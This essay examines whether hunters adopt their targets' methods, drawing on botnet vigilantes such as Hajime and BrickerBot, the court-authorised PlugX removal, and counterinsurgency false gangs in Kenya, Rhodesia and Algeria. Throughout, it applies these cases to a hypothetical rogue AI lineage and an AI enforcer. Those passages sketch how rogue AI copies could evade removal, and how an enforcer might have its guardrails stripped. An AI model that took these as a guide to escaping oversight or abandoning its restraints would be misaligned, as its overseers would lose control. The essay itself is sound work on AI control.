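I think Weaver and Ellis are right about healthy machines. Infected ones are harder, and they concede that malicious programs often switch off protective software, so patch management cannot reliably recover those machines either. Patch management also reaches only computers whose owners have installed it. Many of the machines on which Blaster survived belonged to people who did not know or care that their machines were infected, and vigilantes later wrote their own hunters for neglected devices like these.

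## Two ways of clearing infected devices

By 2016 many of the neglected machines on the internet were home routers, cameras and video recorders. A program called Mirai logged in to them with factory-set passwords that nobody had changed. It joined them into a botnet, a network of infected machines controlled by the same people, and its operators used it to overwhelm websites with traffic. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices in 2016, falling to 100,000 in 2017.

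Hajime and BrickerBot, each released by an anonymous author, targeted the same devices without permission. Hajime occupied the devices and BrickerBot disabled them. In 2024 and 2025, authorities in several countries removed a different program, PlugX, under legal supervision, and they behaved much less like the program they were removing.

### Hajime

Edwards and Profetis (2016) discovered Hajime in October 2016, about two weeks after Mirai's source code became public. Like Mirai, Hajime guessed default passwords, and it skipped many of the same addresses, including those of the US Department of Defense. Once inside a device, it blocked four ports (the numbered channels through which a device accepts connections), including two that Mirai used to get in. Herwig and colleagues presume it did this to prevent a second infection. In a message distributed to the infected devices, Hajime's author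 claimed to be a well-meaning hacker who was securing them. Herwig and colleagues knew of no attacks by Hajime.

Hajime's protection did not last long. Herwig and colleagues tracked Hajime for four months in 2018 and found that half of its copies disappeared within about five hours, perhaps because the devices restarted. Until late March 2018, Hajime could not survive a restart, so a device that had just restarted was open to Mirai again. Hajime had to keep reinfecting the devices it protected, whereas Welchia's patch, when it worked, protected a machine permanently.

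Hajime usually had about 40,000 active copies. In March 2018 its author added an attack on MikroTik routers that was taken from leaked CIA hacking tools. The copies checked for updates at midnight, and their number rose from about 43,000 in the hour before midnight to 71,000 in the hour after. In May the author added attacks on two flaws in another kind of router, ten days after researchers had made the flaws public. The number of copies peaked 31 hours later at 95,746.

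Hajime's author also seems to have borrowed from Mirai after launching Hajime. On 26 November 2016 Mirai began to exploit a flaw in the remote-configuration service of home routers, and Hajime began to do the same on 27 December. Herwig and colleagues could compare the two because routers without the flaw mistook the attacker's command for a website name and tried to look it up, which sent a query to the internet's root servers. Hajime, the self-described protector, accounted for 96.6% of the roughly 125 million attempts in their sample, about 29 times Mirai's 3.3%, although some of the later attempts may have had another cause.

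Hajime had previously relied on passwords, so this looks like its methods converging with Mirai's. But the flaw was in the news by then, and an author who wanted to reach more devices might have exploited it even if Mirai never had.

Hajime was stealthy from the start, so its stealth isn't evidence of convergence. Mirai took orders from central servers. Radware's *Hajime IoT Botnet* describes how Hajime's copies instead passed updates to one another through BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, under labels that changed daily. According to siliconindia's *Hajime Botnet Continues to Grow*, this made the traffic harder for internet providers to identify and filter.

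Hajime's purpose did not visibly change, but device owners had only its author's word for what that purpose was. An update to Hajime's core program reached nearly every copy within about a day. Herwig and colleagues warned that the author could have used the same channel to order a large, coordinated attack.

### BrickerBot

BrickerBot's author, who used the name janit0r, left a much fuller account of how a hunter can change. Most of it comes from *Internet Chemotherapy* (2017), a farewell text that compares destroying insecure devices to treating cancer.

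By this account, janit0r began in 2015 with a "non-destructive" clean-up of internet providers' networks. In November 2016, Mirai began to exploit a router flaw that janit0r thought so dangerous that there was no choice but to sabotage other people's equipment. The first response, written hastily, only deleted a setting that routers need to reach the internet. Later versions overwrote a device's storage, which could disable it permanently. In Help Net Security's *BrickerBot bricked 2 million IoT devices, its author claims*, janit0r said that BrickerBot first tried to secure a device and destroyed it only as "plan B".

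All the totals come from janit0r, who claimed about 200,000 disabled devices by January 2017 and more than two million by late April, as Silicon UK reported, and more than ten million by December. The security company F5's *BrickerBot* treats the last figure as a claim and notes that it would be a tiny share of the 8.4 billion connected devices then forecast to be in use. The number of vulnerable devices would be a better comparison, but nobody knew it.

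The farewell text also describes janit0r seizing more and more resources. Janit0r claimed to have taken over hundreds of thousands of internet providers' routers to watch the internet and launch attacks. In March 2017 janit0r enlarged this network and added new methods of attack in response to three rival botnets. Some passwords leaked from the hacked cameras suggested that the cameras belonged to airports. Janit0r commented "Oops" and resolved to get better at recognising risky targets.

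Larger operations followed anyway. In July 2017, according to janit0r, BrickerBot disabled a few hundred thousand modems in India. In August, an attack on Latin American networks left a few million mobile phone customers in Venezuela without service. In September, BrickerBot disabled over a million cameras and recorders in three weeks. Janit0r saw reports of the harm and carried on, so the repeated harm was not accidental.

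If janit0r's account is true, BrickerBot is clearer evidence of convergence than either Welchia or Hajime, because it can be compared with an earlier, more restrained project and janit0r named the opponent that prompted the change. But janit0r wrote the account afterwards and had an obvious motive to present the destruction as necessary.

BrickerBot also went further than Mirai, its target, by disabling devices. Mirai's operators needed the devices to keep working, because a broken camera cannot flood a website with traffic. An AI enforcer running in its owners' data centre would, like BrickerBot, have no use for the infected machines, so it would need a rule against damaging them.

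It is unclear whether the destruction achieved much. The farewell text cites a report by the internet company Akamai that very large flooding attacks fell by 89% between the first quarters of 2016 and 2017. F5 had also noticed a lull in attacks on such devices and suggested vigilantes might be responsible, but lacked the data to confirm this. It added that an owner might replace a destroyed device with one just as insecure. By the end of 2017 a new strain of Mirai was spreading quickly, and janit0r retired, citing threats to their own safety.

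### A control server for seven dollars

PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers, and hackers have used it for more than 15 years. The FBI believes that the Chinese government pays Mustang Panda, one of the groups that use PlugX. In 2020 somebody built a version that spread on USB flash drives. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how it worked. A person who opened an infected drive saw what looked like an ordinary shortcut. Clicking on it displayed the drive's real files but also copied PlugX onto the computer, which then infected every other drive plugged into it.

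Each copy contacted the same numerical internet address for orders. By September 2023 the server there had stopped responding, and Aimé and Meslay, researchers at the French security company Sekoia, acquired the address for $7. They were soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months, requests came from more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 active on a typical day. The number of computers may differ, because one computer can change its address and many can share one.

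PlugX did not verify the identity of the server it contacted. It encrypted its messages with a key in two parts, one stored in the program and the other supplied by the server, so anyone who controlled the server's address could send it commands. This made the abandoned botnet dangerous, since another buyer of the address could have used it. The same weakness allowed the researchers to remove PlugX from infected devices, and they found two ways to do so.

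The first method used a self-delete command that PlugX's makers had built in. The server could clean any infected computer with the same single reply, but infected flash drives stayed infected. The second method took six replies and installed a small cleaning program, which would also clean a flash drive if it was plugged in at the time. Aimé and Meslay called the second method "very intrusive" because it rearranged folders and deleted files that PlugX had collected.

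The cleaning program reused PlugX's code, and the researchers showed the two side by side at a conference under the heading "Find the differences". The code was nearly the same, but the behaviour was opposite because the cleaning program stopped after one job and did not spread. The reverse happened in Core War, where programs with different code came to behave alike.

### What the courts allowed

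Sekoia offered the commands to national authorities rather than sending them on its own authority, and built a website where each country could choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of their infections, 22 showed interest in removing them, and ten went ahead under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor's office and a French police cyber unit. The campaign mainly used the less intrusive method and sent 59,475 cleaning messages to 5,539 addresses.

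In the United States, the FBI needed a warrant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, an FBI agent's sworn statement from December 2024, gives the legal basis, a federal rule that lets a judge authorise remote access to computers when hackers have damaged machines in at least five judicial districts. The warrant allowed the FBI to request each infected computer's address and, if the computer was in the United States, to send it the self-delete command. The FBI could not copy the owner's files or change anything else. It had tested the command and found that it did not affect anything legitimate on the computers.

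Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI had to keep returning to court. It obtained nine, the first in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. Under these warrants, the FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

The owners did not consent to the operation or, as SecurityWeek noted, know about it. The FBI asked the court to let it delay telling them until January 2025, because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change the malware. It then notified them through their internet providers. This was stealth by the definition used here, but the FBI, unlike Hajime's author, answered to judges who knew about the operation in advance, and the owners learned of it afterwards.

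| Trait | Hajime | BrickerBot, by its author's account | PlugX removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | New ways in spread within hours | Quick responses to rival botnets | Slow: eleven months from acquiring the address to the first US warrant |
| Stealth | Control traffic hidden in a file-sharing network | Attacks launched from other people's routers | Hidden from owners for a time, but not from the courts |
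| Seizure of resources | Up to 95,746 devices at once | Hundreds of thousands of routers | A brief use of malware already on the computer |
| Tolerance of collateral damage | No known attack, but a great deal of scanning | High and knowingly repeated | Low: testing found no harm to legitimate functions |

### The infection that remained

The operation could not reach unplugged flash drives, computers on networks without internet access, or countries that did not take part. Aimé and Meslay thought that spreading by flash drive made the worm nearly unstoppable.

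Suppose people in an office regularly share infected drives. The hunters clean an infected computer after one day on average, and a clean computer catches PlugX from the drives again after 30 days on average. Each computer is then infected for one day in every 31, so about 3% are infected at any time. If the hunters stop, half the computers will be infected again in about three weeks.

The real reinfection rate is unknown, but two signs suggest that it mattered. The international campaign sent nearly 11 cleaning messages per address, though some addresses would have covered several computers. The FBI also reported "a consistent rate of disinfection" from August to December. That rate should have fallen if the number of infected computers had been shrinking steadily.

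A rogue lineage could return in the same way from copies on backup disks or switched-off machines. Its hunters would have to keep working long after the visible copies were gone, and their temporary powers might become permanent.

### Entering machines one by one

Courts have also let the FBI clear infected devices without a captured control server. In 2021 the FBI sought a warrant to enter Microsoft Exchange email servers and uninstall web shells, small programs that hackers could use to get back in. The affidavit, published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2021), relied on the same federal rule as the PlugX warrants.

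An April 2026 operation called Masquerade went further. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* describes how a Russian military intelligence unit had taken over routers in homes and small offices and changed the settings that tell a router where to look up website names. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the FBI sent commands to thousands of these routers without their owners' prior knowledge. The commands collected evidence, restored the settings and closed the route the hackers had used to get in.

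Like Hajime, the FBI closed the way into the devices, but it had safeguards that Hajime lacked. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Thwarts DNS Hijacking Network Controlled by Russian APT28 Hackers*, the FBI tested the commands extensively on the affected TP-Link models, and owners could undo the changes with the reset button. A warrant therefore determines who decides on a hunter's methods and how far they may go, but it does not keep those methods different from the target's.

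Two other operations followed later in the year. On 1 September, prosecutors in Los Angeles announced a multinational effort to dismantle Sality, a Russian botnet used to steal cryptocurrency (KESQ, *Russian malicious software operation dismantled, feds in LA say*, 2026). *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November US authorities removed a program called Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seized website names that criminals had used with it. Investigators had linked Gootloader to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims.

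### Why this might not work against an adaptive AI

The central server was the main reason the PlugX hunters stayed restrained. Infected computers contacted them through it, so they did not have to scan the internet or break into anything new. Hajime had no such server. Its copies took updates from one another, and the list of updates carried a cryptographic signature, so an outsider could not simply issue a self-delete command.

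Herwig and colleagues considered several ways of shutting down Hajime's communications. BitTorrent's users could refuse to handle the labels that Hajime used, but Hajime could then switch to the labels of legitimate files, and blocking it would block those files too. Defenders could flood the network with false members to isolate the copies. They could also block the copies' addresses, but that would cut off innocent people who shared those addresses. Herwig and colleagues concluded that none of these methods would work satisfactorily without harming BitTorrent. A rogue AI's copies might not need to communicate at all, because each could make its own plans.

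Testing would also be less reliable with a rogue AI. The FBI tested one command on one unchanging version of PlugX. A result from one copy of a rogue AI might not apply to another that had altered its software or learned from earlier removals.

Warrants must specify which machines the authorities may enter. In the PlugX warrants, investigators could identify infected computers by the address the machines contacted. A rogue AI running on a public model might have no such mark distinguishing it from legitimate installations. Investigators would also need other countries to cooperate, and only ten of the 34 that asked Sekoia for records went on to remove PlugX.

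The PlugX hunters also had plenty of time, because nobody was fighting back. Mustang Panda had lost the address before Sekoia acquired it, and the worm could not rewrite itself. Still, the FBI feared that the hackers would change the malware if they heard about the operation. A rogue AI could discover such an operation on its own by noticing that its copies were disappearing. Hajime gained some 28,000 copies in an hour, which would hardly have given a court time to read an application.

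A lineage without a central server may still depend on something central. If it rents processors or pays for services, companies can close its accounts. If it runs only on stolen machines, its hunters will probably have to enter them one at a time, as the FBI did with the routers, and their methods will look more like Hajime's. Short warrants would then matter more, because the enforcer's owners would have to justify any wider powers to a judge every two weeks, whereas janit0r needed nobody's agreement to move from cleaning devices to destroying them.

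## Soldiers disguised as insurgents in Kenya and Rhodesia

The program that Sekoia's researchers wrote to clean PlugX off computers had nearly the same code as PlugX. Armies have tried something similar with people, in pseudo-operations. According to *Pseudo Operations and Counterinsurgency* (Cline, 2005), a study published by the US Army War College, these operations use organised teams, whereas police officers who infiltrate a group usually go under cover alone.

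In an early example, the Philippine constabulary formed a unit called Force X in 1948 to fight the Huks, a communist-led rebel movement. Four captured Huks taught the unit's 47 members to talk and act like rebels. On the island of Panay, 20 former Huks and three intelligence agents posed as a Huk unit for three months, then invited the local rebel commanders to a barbecue and killed or captured nearly all of them.

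Teams of soldiers disguised as insurgents are stealthy by design. Their record in Kenya and Rhodesia offers evidence on whether people who have to look like the enemy also start to act like it.

### Learning to pass as Mau Mau

The Mau Mau were insurgents, mostly from the Kikuyu people, who fought British rule in Kenya from 1952. In *Gangs and Counter-gangs*, Frank Kitson (1960) recalled arriving in Kenya in 1953 as a 26-year-old British officer with no intelligence training. In April 1954 a prisoner he calls James agreed to work for him. James led patrols to his former comrades and, as a joke, taught seven of Kitson's African staff the Mau Mau's slang, handshakes and signs. Kitson had also heard that a large gang had met an intelligence officer's African assistants by chance and mistaken them for supporters. He decided to send out false gangs deliberately.

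James and a few others, dressed as Mau Mau, would approach a real gang and talk to its members while the rest of the patrol hid nearby. Afterwards the patrol could arrange another meeting, guide soldiers to the place or attack at once. Kitson preferred to collect information, because the Mau Mau would soon have realised what was happening if soldiers had arrived after every visit.

One night a gang ran into a whole patrol, including Eric Holyoak, a tall, fair-haired white Kenyan. James told them that Holyoak was a senior Asian leader of the Mau Mau, and in the dark the gang believed him. White officers then began to disguise themselves too. According to Nation's *Mau Mau insiders helped the British capture Kimathi*, the officers darkened their skin with burnt cork and boot polish and wore wigs made from the hair of dead fighters.

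Kitson avoided recruiting committed believers and preferred prisoners who had joined the Mau Mau for adventure. He called their training "taming". A new prisoner lived in chains on poor food, then washed dishes under guard, and finally received a weapon and full trust. On a recruit's first patrol, an officer sometimes carried only a sword and lent the recruit his pistol. Refusing to join could be dangerous, since the British had hanged about 1,000 captured insurgents by 1956, according to Cline. Still, hardly any recruits deserted or betrayed their teams.

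Kitson relied on former insurgents to judge each newcomer, because their lives depended on getting it right. Engineers might similarly retrain a captured copy of a rogue AI and send it back among related copies. But they could not safely rely on other retrained copies to vet it, since copies of the same model might all have the same hidden aims.

The false gangs grew to some 200 men in about a year. Kitson thought they had probably accounted for more gang members and weapons than any of the large military operations of the previous six months. He was judging his own work, but army headquarters also liked the method enough to expand it.

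### Playing the part

The disguise soon required some violence. James, posing as a senior officer, once found two members of a real gang drunk, which Mau Mau rules forbade. A leader who ignored this would have lost his authority, so James held a trial and had them whipped and fined. Kitson, waiting outside in the dark, heard the whipping and was alarmed until his men explained. He kept the fines because he needed money to pay informers.

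Other violence was a choice. Later in 1954 Francis Erskine, an officer in the Kenya Regiment, began using false gangs as Kitson did, but mainly to kill. Kitson worried that Erskine was risking the secret for unimportant targets, but he had no authority over him. He was also impressed by how many insurgents Erskine killed, and eventually lent him former prisoners.

Kitson also wondered how the disguise was affecting him. In 1955 he spent two days in the forest as a member of a false gang, prayed with his men to the Kikuyu god and sang their songs against the whites. For a moment he felt that he should rise up and kill the whites too. That night he asked himself, "Was I really thinking like a terrorist?" He went back to hunting the Mau Mau, so his aims had not changed, and he believed it had probably helped him to think a little like his enemy. But Kitson is a limited witness, because he wrote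 as a colonial officer who believed that most Kikuyu were really glad of the white presence.

### The Selous Scouts

In 1965 the white minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain to avoid majority rule. Two African nationalist armies, ZANLA and ZIPRA, fought the government. *Counter-insurgency in Rhodesia* (Cilliers, 1985) describes how ZANLA won over villagers in the north-east in 1972 before it began its attacks. Within weeks the government's informers there had stopped passing on information.

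The Rhodesian government turned to disguising its forces as insurgents. The first formal team, in January 1973, consisted of two African policemen and four captured insurgents. That November, Major Ronald Reid-Daly began to build a larger unit, the Selous Scouts, which pretended to be a unit of trackers. It grew from about 120 men to around 1,500, and over the years it recruited some 800 captured insurgents.

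Recruitment began with medical care. A former insurgent would visit a wounded prisoner in hospital and talk about the hardships of life in the bush. The prisoner also knew that the courts could hang him. If he agreed to join, he received a lump sum and a soldier's salary, and his family could move to the Scouts' base. Cline notes that the Scouts tested a recruit's loyalty to the unit, not to the Rhodesian government.

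Once villagers and insurgents had accepted a team, it reported where the real insurgents were, and soldiers arrived by helicopter. This worked better against ZANLA than against the more disciplined ZIPRA. ZANLA's groups were loosely organised, had no radios and could not easily check a stranger's story. Disguise would also be of little use against a rogue AI lineage whose copies identified one another with secret keys, unless the enforcer had captured a key.

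At first, Reid-Daly's teams were supposed to kill only if the insurgents had discovered them or the target was exceptionally valuable. By 1976 the Scouts were attacking camps in neighbouring countries in large motorised columns. The raids had a military reason, because the insurgents had gained bases in Mozambique after it became independent in 1975. But Cline found that much of the pressure for them came from the Scouts' own leaders. Reid-Daly wrote that the raids raised morale and relieved the tedium of work inside Rhodesia. Rapid expansion had also lowered the quality of recruits, which made disguise less effective and direct attack more attractive. Boredom and expansion therefore explain part of the Scouts' increased violence, so the change was only partly convergence with the insurgents.

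### Where the figure of 68% came from

The best-known evidence for the Scouts' success is a 1978 study by Rhodesia's Directorate of Military Intelligence, which attributed 68% of insurgent deaths inside the country to the Scouts. Regular soldiers had carried out most of these killings after the Scouts located the insurgents. The figure reasonably measures the value of the Scouts' information, but it does not show how many people they killed.

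The number itself is open to doubt. Special Branch, the police intelligence service that directed the Scouts' work, had ordered them not to pass information directly to the directorate. The army's intelligence system was also weak, and most units below brigade level had only a corporal as their intelligence officer. The count of dead insurgents may have been wrong too, since soldiers could shoot civilians for breaking a curfew and record them as insurgents.

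Later writers have broadened the claim. The US Department of Defense (2023) credits the Scouts with "neutralizing" 68% of the guerrillas killed *or captured* inside Rhodesia by 1980. This version adds prisoners and two more years of war. The percentage leaves out the raids abroad, which, according to Reid-Daly, accounted for most of the insurgent casualties the Scouts caused.

Even if the true share was half as large, the Scouts' information was important. But deaths are a poor measure of progress in such a war. According to Cilliers, government forces killed 468 insurgents between December 1972 and late 1974 and lost 48 of their own. In the last year of that period, the estimated number of insurgents inside Rhodesia rose from about 145, in the north-east, to between 300 and 400.

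### What the disguise required

Much of what disguised teams did had little to do with being believed.

| What the teams did | Did the disguise require it? |
|---|---|
| Copied the enemy's clothes, slang and signs | Yes |
| Recruited captured insurgents | Nearly always, because the real insurgents kept changing their codes |
| Spread insurgent propaganda in villages | Often, because villagers expected it |
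| Whipped or fined insurgents for breaking their own rules | Sometimes, to keep a false leader's authority |
| Staged attacks on villages or government forces | Seldom, though it could win an area's trust |
| Broke local customs so that villagers would blame the insurgents | No |
| Killed ordinary insurgents soon after meeting them | No, and it put the disguise at risk |
| Attacked camps in neighbouring countries | No |

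Staged attacks are the hardest to classify. One team of Scouts faked an attack on a protected village, one of more than 200 guarded settlements into which the government had moved about 750,000 rural people. According to Cline, this shamed the real ZANLA groups nearby into firing mortars at the village regularly.

A disguised AI enforcer could face a similar problem. A rogue copy that suspected a newcomer might ask it to damage a stranger's computer to prove it was genuine. An enforcer with guardrails would reveal itself by refusing. Its owners might then remove the guardrails, and the enforcer would have to cause real harm to keep its disguise.

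The team broke local customs so that villagers would see it and blame the insurgents. The Scouts also posed as members of one nationalist army and attacked the other, which led to gun battles between the two. Some teams repeatedly called in air strikes on insurgents who had left a particular village, so that the insurgents would suspect the villagers of informing and kill them. The Scouts put poisoned food, medicine and clothing into the insurgents' supplies, reportedly killing more than 800.

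The raid on Nyadzonya, a camp in Mozambique, shows how far the Scouts had moved from collecting information. In August 1976, 84 of them got through the gate in vehicles painted like those of Mozambique's army. The disguise did not require them to kill the people inside, but *History of the Selous Scouts*, a sympathetic account, says that they killed 1,028 "terrorists". Cline notes that the United Nations had registered the site as a refugee camp, and that even Reid-Daly described most of the dead as unarmed guerrillas on parade. The patients in the camp's hospital burned to death. According to a 1994 Amnesty International publication, a soldier who took part later recalled hearing beforehand that the camp held unarmed refugees whom the guerrillas could recruit.

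### How secrecy removed the checks

A false gang has to hide its identity from the enemy and also avoid its own side, because government soldiers will shoot at anyone who looks like an insurgent. The Rhodesians dealt with this by creating "frozen areas", where soldiers and police could use only the main roads unless they were guarding a fixed post or patrolling the border barrier. They were not told why the area was closed. The system sometimes failed, and in June 1978 a mistake over boundaries led to the death of a team.

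The same arrangement meant that if a team killed a villager in a frozen area, no policeman would be nearby to investigate, and the survivors would naturally blame the insurgents. An AI enforcer disguised as a rogue copy would create a similar problem, because other security teams would try to delete it. Its owners would have to ask those teams to stay away, and fewer people would then notice if the enforcer did harm.

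Supervision from above was also weak. Most of the Scouts' intelligence went to Special Branch, and local army commanders saw little of it. From 1977 the Scouts answered to the commander of combined operations, who had no staff officers qualified in special forces work, while army headquarters handled only administration and supplies. Cline doubts that any police service could have directly supervised a unit of that size. Colonel Craig Williamson, a former South African security officer, told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that the country's Security Branch had helped to fund the Scouts from a secret account.

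Other officers eventually suspected the Scouts of poaching ivory, and investigators bugged Reid-Daly's office. He publicly confronted the army's commander about the bugging, was convicted by a court martial, and left the army. The poaching remains an allegation, but closing an area to other soldiers and police would have made it easier.

Secrecy also made it hard to establish who had committed a crime, so the Scouts and the insurgents could each blame the other. Robert Mugabe, ZANLA's political leader, accused the Scouts of murdering missionaries but offered no proof. The Catholic Commission for Justice and Peace in Rhodesia believed that the authorities had disciplined an unnamed government unit for killing seven religious figures in 1977. The historian Theodore Gatchel notes that it is difficult to separate the Scouts' real crimes from false accusations and from crimes the insurgents committed.

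Historians disagree about the Selous Scouts. Paul Moorcraft and Peter McLaughlin thought in 1982 that the unit's reputation for brutality was only partly deserved, since most of its members did routine military work. Michael Evans concluded in 2007 that the Scouts had become rogue elements, as guilty of illegal acts as the guerrillas they fought.

In Kenya, Kitson started the secrecy. The law required him to hand captured insurgents to the police for prosecution, but he wanted to keep some, and a superior arranged for him to do so. A colleague had already heard complaints that real gangs frightened loyal villagers enough without false ones. Kitson expected more objections, so he told only a few senior officers about the idea until he could prove that it worked. Business Daily's *How the British government used reformists to capture Mau Mau* concludes that such operations made it easy for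 abuses to go unchecked.

Some of this secrecy was unnecessary. The teams had to hide their identity from insurgents to stay alive, but a judge or an independent inspector could have known about their work without exposing them. Judges knew about the FBI's PlugX removals, for example, without giving them away. An AI enforcer could also record everything it did in disguise and send the record to an independent court. This would help establish who had caused a harm, provided the enforcer could not edit the record and the rogue AI could not read it.

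### Whether disguise made force more selective

Defenders of pseudo-operations can reply that the alternatives were worse. To break the Mau Mau organisation in Nairobi in 1954, the British planned to round up about 100,000 Africans, question the 70,000 Kikuyu among them and detain around 10,000. A false gang could find a particular leader without mass arrests. Cline found that the Kenyan teams usually tried to capture insurgents, because a prisoner could provide information and perhaps join the team. The teams therefore had a practical reason for restraint, as long as they were used to gather intelligence.

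Rhodesia's other measures were also harsh. In a January 1978 poster quoted by Cilliers, the government ordered people in one district to stay indoors until noon each day and warned that soldiers would shoot anyone on high ground and any child who left the village. A team that could identify ten insurgents was clearly more selective than these orders.

But disguise was often used alongside such measures. The poster, for example, appeared more than four years after Reid-Daly began forming the Scouts. In Malaya, where the British fought a communist insurgency at about the same time as in Kenya, disguised teams found camps for aircraft to bomb.

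An operation in Kenya in August 1955 combined a selective patrol with an indiscriminate sweep. Holyoak led a false gang into a forest to find a Mau Mau leader called Waruingi, and his men killed three of the insurgents they met. The patrol's information then helped to direct the sweep, in which some 15,000 local people, mostly women with long knives, cut through the undergrowth and, in Kitson's words, "killed anything that moved". They hacked to death an insurgent whom Holyoak had wounded. Two tribal policemen waiting in ambush shot Waruingi.

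Disguise could therefore reduce harm to bystanders only if it replaced bombing and sweeps. The owners of an AI enforcer could likewise add infiltration to mass deletion and then mistakenly cite the infiltration as proof of restraint.

### Defeat and what followed

The Scouts' military success did not save the government they served. South Africa, the government's main supporter, withdrew much of its help because it was angry about the Nyadzonya raid. The following month Prime Minister Ian Smith accepted the principle of majority rule under South African pressure. Mugabe won the 1980 election and disbanded the Scouts. Ken Flower, the head of Rhodesian intelligence, later called his encouragement of the unit his worst mistake of the war.

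The Rhodesian government was unlikely to win the support of its people while it denied most of them power, so the Scouts were not mainly to blame for its defeat. The historian Leopold Scholtz argues from five southern African wars that winning over the population matters more than destroying the enemy's army. According to Cilliers, one disguised team that posed as ZANLA was shocked by the "wild sometimes ecstatic" welcome it received from villagers. The welcome showed how popular the enemy was, but the government mostly used what its teams learned to find people to kill.

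The methods outlasted the war. Most of the white Scouts moved to South Africa and joined its security forces, and former Scouts made up much of the first intake of Koevoet, a police unit that committed many abuses in Namibia. According to Declassified UK, Kitson took his experience of false gangs to Northern Ireland. The nationalist politician Paddy Devlin said that Kitson had probably done more than anyone else to damage relations between Catholics and the security forces there. Members of a disbanded unit keep what they have learned. The owners of an AI enforcer would have to delete its weights and its records of the hunt to be sure that nobody could reuse them, but investigators would need some of those records to find out what it had done.

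## French revolutionary-war doctrine in Algeria

The false gangs in Kenya copied the Mau Mau's appearance. In the 1950s, a group of French officers went further and tried to copy the system they thought communists used to control a whole population. Some of these officers later tried to overthrow their own government, so their history is a test of whether copying an enemy's methods can change a group's aims.

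In 1954 France lost a war in Indochina to the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement for Vietnamese independence. That November the National Liberation Front (FLN) began an uprising in Algeria, where about a million European settlers lived among some nine million Muslims. Because Algeria was legally part of France, the government could more easily send conscripts there, and it had sent more than a million by the end of the war.

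### Parallel hierarchies

Charles Lacheroy, a colonial infantry officer, took command of a district in southern Vietnam in 1951. The French had more men and better equipment than the Viet Minh, but they lost control of many villages every night. *A Total War of the Mind* (Finch, 2017) describes how Lacheroy attributed this to what he called *parallel hierarchies*. Every villager belonged to an association for people of the same sex, age or occupation, and also to a territorial organisation that ran from the village up to the state. The Communist Party, which included at most a tenth of the population, directed both. Lacheroy compared a population controlled this way to a firmly held glass, into which one can pour whatever one likes. The liquid stood for propaganda, which the French called psychological action.

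He also described how such a war develops. It begins with apparently random bombings that attract attention. The rebels then kill minor figures such as park wardens to make ordinary people afraid to talk to the police. Small armed groups and political organisers follow, and these grow into larger units and a more specialised administration. By the end, the rebels have regular troops, and each government official has a rebel counterpart who makes his decisions unenforceable.

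If Lacheroy was right, the army could not defeat guerrillas by killing them. It would have to control the population, which meant taking on police work, administration and political education.

In *Modern Warfare* (1961), Roger Trinquier, a paratroop officer who had served in Indochina, called for a census of every house and a resident in each block who would answer to the authorities for the others. He also defended torture. In his view, a terrorist avoids the dangers a soldier accepts in battle, so a captured terrorist who refused to identify his organisation should expect specialists to force the information out of him.

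### Copying a partly imaginary enemy

The doctrine's account of the Viet Minh was unreliable. According to *Vanguards of the Counter-revolution*, a study of the doctrine's links with the far right, communist writings of the time do not mention parallel hierarchies. Lacheroy worked mainly from documents captured in the south, where the Viet Minh were weaker than in the north. In 1945 the Vietnamese Communist Party had only 5,000 members in a country of 23 million. Even Lacheroy's five phases did not fit the war in Indochina. The historian Christopher Goscha found that the Viet Minh's general plan for organising people did resemble Lacheroy's description, but they were far from total control.

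Some of the ideas came from Europe. Lacheroy's main source on propaganda was Sergei Chakhotin's *The Rape of the Masses*, which used conditioned reflexes to explain how fascists manipulated crowds. Chakhotin was a pupil of the physiologist Ivan Pavlov.

The officers were therefore trying to match an opponent more powerful than the one that had beaten them. The owners of an AI enforcer could make the same mistake if they overestimated a rogue AI and removed the enforcer's restraints to match abilities the rogue AI did not have.

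The copying was most direct where officers had experienced the methods themselves. Survivors of Viet Minh prison camps were among the keenest supporters of psychological action. The French took from those camps almost all of their programme for captured Algerian fighters, which first broke down the prisoner's personality and then isolated him morally. They also used guided group discussions and self-criticism, and added quotations from the Quran. The ethnographer Jean Servier complained that the survivors wanted to do in Algeria what they had suffered in Indochina.

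One survivor, Captain de Braquilanges, objected that destroying and remaking a prisoner's mind was incompatible with French values. Another, Lieutenant-Colonel André Bruge, took over the army's counter-guerrilla school at Arzew in 1957. Officers arriving in Algeria had to take its two-week course, which used the Viet Minh's method of guided discussion to win them over to the doctrine.

The French case is stronger evidence than Welchia that hunters adopt their opponents' methods, because the French army had not trained its officers in these methods before Indochina, and some of those who introduced them had learned them as prisoners.

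### The Battle of Algiers

In March 1956 the French parliament gave the government emergency powers in Algeria. In January 1957, after the FLN began bombing cafés in Algiers, the civil authorities handed police powers in the city to General Jacques Massu and his paratroopers. Soldiers guarded 200 sensitive points, and 180 six-man patrols went out each day. The army divided the city into blocks, as Trinquier recommended, and made residents answerable for their neighbours.

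Soldiers used torture to make suspects name other members of the FLN, then arrested those people and questioned them in turn. By October they had destroyed the FLN's network in the city. *Vanguards of the Counter-revolution* describes control of the population as an important reason for this success, so it is hard to tell how much the torture contributed.

Paul Teitgen, the civilian official responsible for the Algiers police, signed detention orders for about 24,000 people and calculated that 3,024 of them had disappeared. Colonel Yves Godard, who helped run the operation, disputed the figure. Someone missing from Teitgen's records might have died in custody, been released without a record, or escaped to join the FLN. But soldiers also arrested some people without an order, and Teitgen's count would have missed them. In 2018 the historians Malika Rahal and Fabrice Riceputi began publishing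 the names of people whose families had searched for them after their arrest.

The exact number is still unknown, but the French state no longer denies the practice. In the same year, President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged that soldiers had either tortured the mathematician Maurice Audin to death or killed him after torturing him. He said a legally established system of detention had made this possible.

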